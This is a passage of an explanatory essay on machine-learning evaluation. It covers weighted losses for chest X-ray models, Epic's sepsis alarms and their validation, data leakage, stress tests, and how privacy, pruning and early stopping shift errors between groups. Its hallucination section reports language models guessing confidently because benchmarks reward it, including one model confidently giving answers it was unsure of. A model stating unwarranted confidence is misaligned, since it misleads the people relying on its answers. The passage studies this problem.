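The gains in final decisions were much smaller. The decision score rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. A better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold, so a patient whose adjusted probability moves from 92% to 97% gets the same flag.

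The researchers also tried weights that made every label count equally, however rare, which is close to the balancing LeCun favoured. Adjusting afterwards again gave a lower loss (0.696) than weighting (0.723).

### Why weighting can weaken learning

In Autor and colleagues' explanation of the result, a network has to learn how likely each disease is and turn that likelihood into an output that reflects the costs. Weighting the loss produces the right outputs for whatever the network has learned, but it also changes the incentive to learn, meaning how much the loss falls when the network learns something new.

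Suppose a network cannot yet tell apart a group of patients, half of whom have pneumonia. A faint pattern in the X-rays would split them into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of pneumonia and one with a 20% chance. With ordinary log-loss, learning the pattern cuts the average loss by 28%, from 0.69 to 0.50. With the weighted loss, the best output for every patient was already 99%, and learning the pattern changes it only to 99.7% for one group and 96% for the other. The average loss falls by 15%, from 2.80 to 2.39. Increasing all the weights would not help, because developers would have to compensate with smaller gradient descent steps.

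The effect reverses for patients who are very unlikely to be ill. If a pattern split patients with a 1% chance of pneumonia into groups with 0% and 2% chances, learning it would cut the ordinary loss by 12% and the weighted loss by 32%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn a pattern at extreme probabilities. Only about 0.3% of their training images were labelled pneumonia, so weighting probably strengthened some incentives and weakened others. They did not measure the two effects separately.

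Noise is another possible cause. The training set contained only about 200 pneumonia images, and weighting gave them roughly a quarter of the total weight, so the network may have learned the peculiarities of those images. Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation, based on the classical result that unweighted estimates can be more precise. They find it inadequate because ordinary training without the adjustment did worse than weighted training. This reason is unconvincing, because unadjusted probabilities would do badly on a weighted loss however much the network had learned.

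### How far the finding goes

Because the results were poor without the adjustment, a company that removed the weights from training and forgot to adjust the probabilities would probably end up with a worse model than before. Developers still need to account for the costs, and the finding concerns only when they should do so.

The effect may be small in simpler tasks. In an earlier study with only two labels, pneumonia or not, three of the same researchers found statistically significant but small effects. They suggest that the problem grows with the number of labels. This is plausible, but the two studies were not designed to test it.

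All the single-label tests used an extreme ratio of 99 to 1. The reported figures come from the point in training where each run did best on the test images. Developers could not choose a stopping point that way in practice, but for pneumonia the adjusted predictions had the lower loss throughout training. The test set probably contained only a few dozen pneumonia images, and none of the tests used X-rays from a new source.

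The adjustment also depends on calibrated probabilities. If a network gives patients a 10% chance of pneumonia when only 3% of them have it, the formula turns that 10% into 92% instead of the correct 75%.

### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination persists partly because the usual tests do not account for the harm a false answer can do. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

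A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a benchmark can influence a model's behaviour without being part of its loss function.

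Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower score on the ordinary test therefore seems to have come from declining to answer rather than from having learned fewer facts.

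### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is then

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 points per 100 questions on the ordinary test, and o4-mini −56.2 points.

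Some school exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want to add these instructions to the main benchmarks because developers give less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

One experiment examined how scoring affects a developer's choices by testing a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced false answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, the remedy improved every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

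The remedy also improved all four scores when the researchers applied the 1-point penalty without telling the models about it. The penalty itself therefore seems to matter more than stating it. But stating the rules let the researchers use a different remedy when errors carried no penalty, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This slightly raised accuracy.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because telling a model the penalty for errors helps only if the model can judge when it is likely to be wrong. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy can discourage a useful remedy, but because it did not train any models, it does not show how much such grading has contributed to the models' tendency to guess.

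The proposed tests also face objections, some of them raised by Kalai and colleagues themselves. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test without stated penalties is closer to ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining also ignores useful hedges such as "probably in autumn", and treats harmless and dangerous errors alike. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduces a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, agrees that most benchmarks reward guessing. But its benchmark deducts the same amount for every wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues consider too rigid because the right confidence threshold depends on the stakes.

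### Why rare facts produce errors even from clean data

Scoring may explain why models keep guessing, but not where the false statements come from. Errors in the training text are one source, though Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their proof concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose the text includes many obituaries that give the birthdays of people mentioned nowhere else. A model can learn that a date usually follows "was born on", but no pattern would let it work out the birthday of someone missing from the text. If it writes about such a person in the same style, it will tend to give a plausible date, which will almost always be wrong.

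The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of future requests for birthdays will probably concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Under the theorem's assumptions, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

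s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.2, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 19%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. The theorem extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstaining.

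A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly, and δ would be large. Errors are therefore unavoidable only while developers train the model to match the text closely. Later training can teach it to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

Some false answers have causes other than rare facts. Models often invent books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted them correctly. Letters are hard for language models to count because the models process text in chunks of several letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models rather than missing facts.

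### Whether models now abstain more

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When it appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. Models have become more reliable on such questions.

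Much of this improvement seems to come from higher accuracy rather than more abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record score of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. The benchmark defines this rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right, and its score of 67 implies that it gets 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. But it gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, so a high hallucination rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are false.

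Some newer models abstain less than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, although its overall score improved by 7 points. Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

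Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. On the October benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, so a low rate does not mean that a model has broad knowledge. These results show that developers can train models to abstain much more often, but not all do. They do not show whether changes in grading caused the lower rates.

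### What it would take to settle the question

Accuracy leaves out the cost of a false answer, although it looks like a sensible objective for a language model. The view that developers choose the wrong objective explains this failure well. It does not explain the X-ray result, because the weighted loss represented the doctors' costs correctly and still produced worse predictions than a loss that ignored them. The right objective for judging a model may therefore not be the best one for training it.

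The same problem could arise if developers trained language models with penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model's confidence in a correct answer rises from 10% to 80%. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only when its confidence is above 90%, so it should abstain in both cases. Its score stays at zero, and training would not reward the improvement. It might work better to train the model to give correct answers and calibrated confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use.

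An experiment could test this with copies of one pretrained language model, given the same questions and the same amount of training. Some copies would train on accuracy alone, some on scores with stated penalties for errors, and the rest on accuracy and calibration, with a threshold applied afterwards. All would then answer questions on unfamiliar subjects, with penalties from 0 to 9 points. If the copies trained with penalties scored better than those trained on accuracy alone, that would be good evidence that grading causes some of the guessing. If the copies with a threshold did better still, the finding of Autor and colleagues would extend to language models.

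For X-rays, researchers could vary the weight, the number of labels and the number of pneumonia images one at a time, and choose when to stop training without looking at the test images. If the advantage of adjusting after training disappeared once there were plenty of pneumonia images, noise would be a more likely cause of that advantage than a weaker incentive to learn.

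## Can tests before release predict errors in use?

On all four views of the cause, a bad model can pass a held-out test, but each view suggests a different test that might reveal the fault. If the fault comes from the data, developers should try the model on data collected elsewhere. If they chose the wrong target, they should compare the model's predictions with the outcome they care about, such as illness instead of cost. If the model relies on a misleading pattern, changing that pattern in an input should change the prediction. If the result of training depended on chance, retrained copies of the model should make different predictions.

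Evaluation is one of the eight design choices in Enni and Assent's scheme. When developers evaluate a model, they decide which cases to include, what counts as a correct answer and which predictions to score. Any of these decisions can hide a high error rate, and all three mattered in the evaluation of a widely used hospital alarm.

### An alarm for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes medical record software that serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted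 it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of Epic's development data. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but caught sepsis in only about 12% of them.

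Doctors had usually noticed the patients whom the model caught. Of the 843 it flagged correctly, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The argument about thresholds is weak because Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen this one from within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

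A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers counted different cases as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins, which matters a great deal for a model meant to give early warning.

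### Alerts that came after doctors had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varied only which of the model's predictions counted in the evaluation. They treated four kinds of medical order as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in septic patients.

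| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most to a doctor, because an alert is of little use once treatment has begun. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input. An order for them, like surgical ink beside a mole, reflects human judgment, so some of the model's apparent skill probably came from detecting that a doctor was already worried.

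An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but the comparison may be too harsh because early predictions have less information to draw on. The researchers also used the highest score from each stay during the period that counted. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas sepsis began after a median of five hours, so patients without it may have had more time to reach a high score.

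Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence of the model's positive effect on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The two Michigan studies do not contradict this, because they measured the model's predictions and not their effect on patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

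*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
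|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version of the sepsis model did better than the original at every site. The original, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

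However, the AUC does not show how many cases a hospital would catch at a given threshold, or how many alerts its staff would receive. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case that began within the next 12 hours. The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching only about 42% of all cases there.

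Alerts sent during live use might also distort the test. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, and a false alarm could then be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched models, which suggests the effect was small. But the original model had already been sending alerts at all four hospital systems, so the earlier rates might have included the same effect.

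Even the official onset of sepsis may be the wrong target for prediction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the new model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met the definition.

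### The same predictions, scored differently

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of predictions from the new model against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition based on US hospital quality rules, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance.

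Counting predictions differently made a larger difference at three hospitals in the Boston area. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, first gave each of 31,951 stays a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. They then checked, at every hour of each stay, whether the recent scores correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

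The hourly method is closer to what staff experience because it counts false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis, but it may still understate the model's ability. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and found an AUC of 0.84. Their hospitals had retrained the model locally, and those in the other study had not. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, which excluded any accuracy the model gained from the fact that most sepsis begins early in a stay.

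### Information that will be missing in use

Kamran and colleagues describe the original model's reliance on doctors' orders as a form of *data leakage*, in which a model does better in testing by using information that will be unavailable or unhelpful in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. This works very well on past records, but a new patient without a diagnosis would not be taking the drugs, and a patient who takes them does not need the prediction.

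Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups. In one group, the model uses inputs it should not have, such as the blood pressure drugs. In another, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for instance when the same record appears in both. In the third, the test examples differ from the cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about. For example, researchers in one study claimed to predict mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested their model on further images from patients in the training data.

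The two researchers found reviews from 17 scientific fields that had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because they come from reviews conducted to find errors. The share of papers with problems also varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one covering neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one covering law.

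Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect of leakage on research that predicts civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

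### How an overall score hides a failing group

The new sepsis model's AUC of 0.89 at Dutta and colleagues' hospitals is also less impressive than it looks. About 68% of the patients had visited an emergency department and gone home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

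The overall figure is higher because the AUC compares patients who have sepsis with those who do not, and many of the latter are easy to recognize. Suppose the model scores a random sepsis patient above 95% of the people who are soon sent home, but above only 75% of those ill enough to be admitted. If 70% of the patients without sepsis are in the easy group, the overall AUC is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.89

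A hospital could raise this number without improving the model at all, simply by including more people with minor injuries in the test.

Age had a similar effect in Tuttle and colleagues' data. The AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The false positive rate was 32% in this group and 12% overall. The model performed similarly across sexes and races, so splitting the results that way would not have revealed the problem. Septic patients may be harder to distinguish from others in the older group because more older patients are seriously ill. That would explain the gap, but it would not make the alerts more useful for elderly patients.

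### Three kinds of stress test

Checking a model's results by age is one of three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Before each test, developers must state how they expect the model to behave, so that the result can show whether that expectation was wrong.

A *stratified* test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares the model's performance on them. It can find a subgroup on which the model does badly, but only if someone has recorded who belongs to it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) reports that many collections of medical images lack adequate social and demographic information. Small groups also give imprecise results. Tuttle and colleagues' model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, but there were only 54 such cases, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points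 either way.

In a *shifted* test, developers measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in some chosen way. They might use images from another hospital or camera, or blur the ones they have. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from Indiana in this way. A shifted test can reveal a failure even if no one has guessed its cause, but it will miss the failure if the new data contain the same shortcut, as they might with surgical ink.

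A *contrastive* test changes one thing in an individual input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For an X-ray model, developers could erase the metal token from each image and compare the predictions before and after. This is a direct way to show what a model relies on, and it can expose a reliance that does not show up in average accuracy. But developers have to suspect a feature before they can alter it, and clumsy editing can leave traces that affect the prediction.

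Some errors can get past all three. If the labels record the wrong thing, as medical costs did in the health program, a model can pass every test that uses those labels. Tests before release also cannot cover later changes. Dombrowski and colleagues call such changes *data drift* and give the examples of a shift in the patient population and a new disease. They recommend monitoring models after release, but note that hospitals have not widely adopted the available methods, especially for imaging. Testing a model's predictions also does not measure how staff will respond to them, including whether staff will start ignoring alerts.

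### Whether accuracy in the laboratory carries over

There is stronger evidence that a test before release can predict which of two models will be better in use than that it can predict how accurate a model will be. The revised sepsis model beat the original at all four health systems, despite large differences between the systems. In D'Amour and colleagues' image tests, the larger network was more accurate than the smaller one on ordinary photographs and on every unusual set they reported. Large differences in test scores probably tend to carry over to use.

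A model's small advantage over another in tests before release often does not carry over to use, as happened with copies of networks that differed only in their random seed. Even a large advantage can disappear if it comes from a shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues made pneumonia more common in one hospital's X-rays than in the other's.

Predicting the level of accuracy is harder. Epic's figures for its original model were far too high for Michigan, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance also varied across nine hospitals. For the revised model, Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86 was close to the results at two of the four health systems and too low for the other two. That forecast was fairly good, but the conditions were favourable because Epic and the researchers used the same definition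 of sepsis and every system had retrained the model on its own patients.

A hospital can get a more direct answer from a silent trial, running the model on current patients without showing staff the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this for five and a half months before their hospitals considered using the revised model. The model had to make each prediction from the information available at the time, and because staff saw no alerts, the alerts could not influence the diagnoses used to judge it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers commonly recommend a similar precaution for detecting leakage, a small-scale release. However, a silent trial tests the model only in the places and months in which it runs, and the hospital cannot learn how doctors react to the alerts until it switches them on.

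## With the same data, do training choices change who bears the errors?

Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that developers express a preference about how a model behaves when they choose its design. Researchers already accept this for accuracy, since they pick architectures, loss functions and optimizers to raise test scores, and Hooker sees no reason to think the same choices don't affect fairness. LeCun had denied that choosing one standard architecture over another makes a system favour any group.

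Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Rare groups are likely to have higher error rates, because mistakes on them hardly affect the average error. A good test of this argument is to keep the data fixed, change one design choice and compare the errors by group.

### Private training

A model can reveal details of the records it learned from. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, let a be the learner, and let O be any set of models it might produce. The learner must satisfy

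Pr(a(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(a(D′) is in O) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

The usual method modifies gradient descent. Each training example has a gradient g, which describes how changing the model's weights would change the loss on that example. Private training *clips* each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

and then adds random noise to the total. Clipping mainly affects unusual examples, because the model fits them badly and their gradients are long. If C is 1, a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its length, while a gradient of length 12 keeps only a twelfth. The noise also does more damage to a rare group, which has few gradients to outweigh it.

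Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training gave 99% accuracy on 2s and 97% on 8s. Private training on the same images gave 98% on 2s and 77% on 8s. Clipping gradients alone or adding noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. Training for longer did not help. The privacy guarantee was also fairly loose, since with ε at 6.23 one record could change the probability of an outcome about 500-fold.

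The pattern was similar in data about people. When the researchers trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in standard English. The tweet result is weaker evidence because, to speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji to about 90% of the tweets that revealed the correct answer.

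Private training may also change what a model relies on. *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* reports that such training made models of census and hospital records rely more on attributes such as race, sex and type of insurance.

### Compression

Developers often shrink a network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. *Pruning* deletes some of its weights, and *quantization* stores the weights with fewer digits. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows average error rates before and after pruning, calculated from the changes the paper reports across ten models.

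| Group | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

Pruning raised the error rate by 36% for older people and 21% for younger people. The results by sex depend on the measure. Hooker and colleagues emphasize that false positives rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women, and they connect this to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. But that 50% rise was only half a percentage point. False negatives rose by nearly 8 percentage points for women and about 5 for men, so pruning did not simply shift errors onto the rarest group.

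Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. When training ends at a minimum of the average loss, the gradient of that average is zero, but the gradient for each group need not be. If group A supplies 90% of the data and group B supplies 10%, then

0.9 g_A + 0.1 g_B = 0

so B's gradient is nine times as long as A's. Pruning moves the weights away from the minimum by some distance d. The resulting increase in group a's loss, R(a), satisfies

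R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × d + ½ λ_a × d² + smaller terms

where λ_a measures how sharply the group's loss curves. It tends to be larger when the model is unsure about many of the group's examples. Because this is an upper limit, it shows which group could lose more, not which group will. In the researchers' experiments with faces, accuracy for white people, 42% of the data, held steady or improved as they pruned more weights. It fell sharply for a mixed group labelled "Others", who made up 7%.

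*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) shows how an average can hide such losses in speech recognition. The researchers removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the part that connects it to a language model. The table gives word error rates, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken.

| Speakers | All 32 layers | 2 removed | 8 removed |
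|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Everyone | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers lowered the average error rate but slightly raised the rate for Black speakers. That small rise could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each version only once and compared seven ethnic groups. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the changes after removing eight layers. The gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, although the rate for Black speakers was about twice that for Asian speakers both before and after. In a separate dataset, pruning did not clearly widen the gaps between accents.

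### Compressed language models

For language models, it is less clear that compression mainly damages knowledge of rare things. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models and tested them on well-known and obscure subjects. Mild compression preserved both kinds of knowledge about equally well. Heavier compression tended to destroy a larger share of the models' knowledge of well-known subjects than of obscure ones. The models still answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately, and they had known few of the obscure facts before compression.

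Effects on social bias can also cancel out in an average. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while average bias scores changed by less than 2%. Answers that a model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch, which suggests that compression often changes close decisions in either direction. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, especially when the quantization was severe, but could reduce toxic language. These trends were broadly similar across demographic groups.

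### Stopping early

Developers often stop training once a model's score on held-out examples no longer improves. In an essay, Hooker cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that networks learn difficult and under-represented features later. Hooker infers that stopping early harms performance on some parts of the data more than others.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a weight a that matters only for group A, 95% of the data, and a weight b that matters only for group B, the other 5%. Both weights start at 0 and should reach 1, and the average loss is

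0.95 × (1 − a)² + 0.05 × (1 − b)²

With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a by 0.905 and the remaining error in b by 0.995. After 50 steps, less than 1% of the original error in a is left, compared with 78% of the error in b. The average loss has fallen by 97%, so a developer might well stop there. Making b as accurate as a was after 50 steps would take about 1,000 steps.

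Real networks share most of their weights between groups, so the effect is probably less extreme. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), which followed networks during training, provides some experimental support. Early in training, the networks strongly exaggerated the correlation between an image's group and its class when the group was easier to recognize, and understated it when the class was easier. The study did not measure each group's accuracy, so the evidence that early stopping shifts errors between social groups remains mostly indirect.

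### Exaggerating a correlation in the data

*Bias amplification* means that a model's predictions differ between groups more than the labels do. Zhao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017. Hall and colleagues studied it by inverting some images, like photographic negatives, to create artificial groups. In one setting they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% of those in the other. The classes were the same size, so 20% of the inverted images belonged to the first class. A model that assigned only 15% of them to that class would amplify the bias by 5 percentage points.

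When the researchers varied the depth and width of networks trained on the same data, very small and very large networks amplified the bias more than those in between. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can use inversion as well as the real features to become more confident. Weight decay had a similar effect. Accuracy was highest with weight decay set to 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Developers who tune only for accuracy may therefore get more amplification than necessary.

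Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, found a related effect in invented data on 5,000 college applicants. Half the applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group, whose members were admitted less often. The models predicted admission for a smaller share of this group than was actually admitted, and the gap grew with stronger *regularization*, a set of techniques, such as weight decay, that keep a model simple.

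### The choice of optimizer

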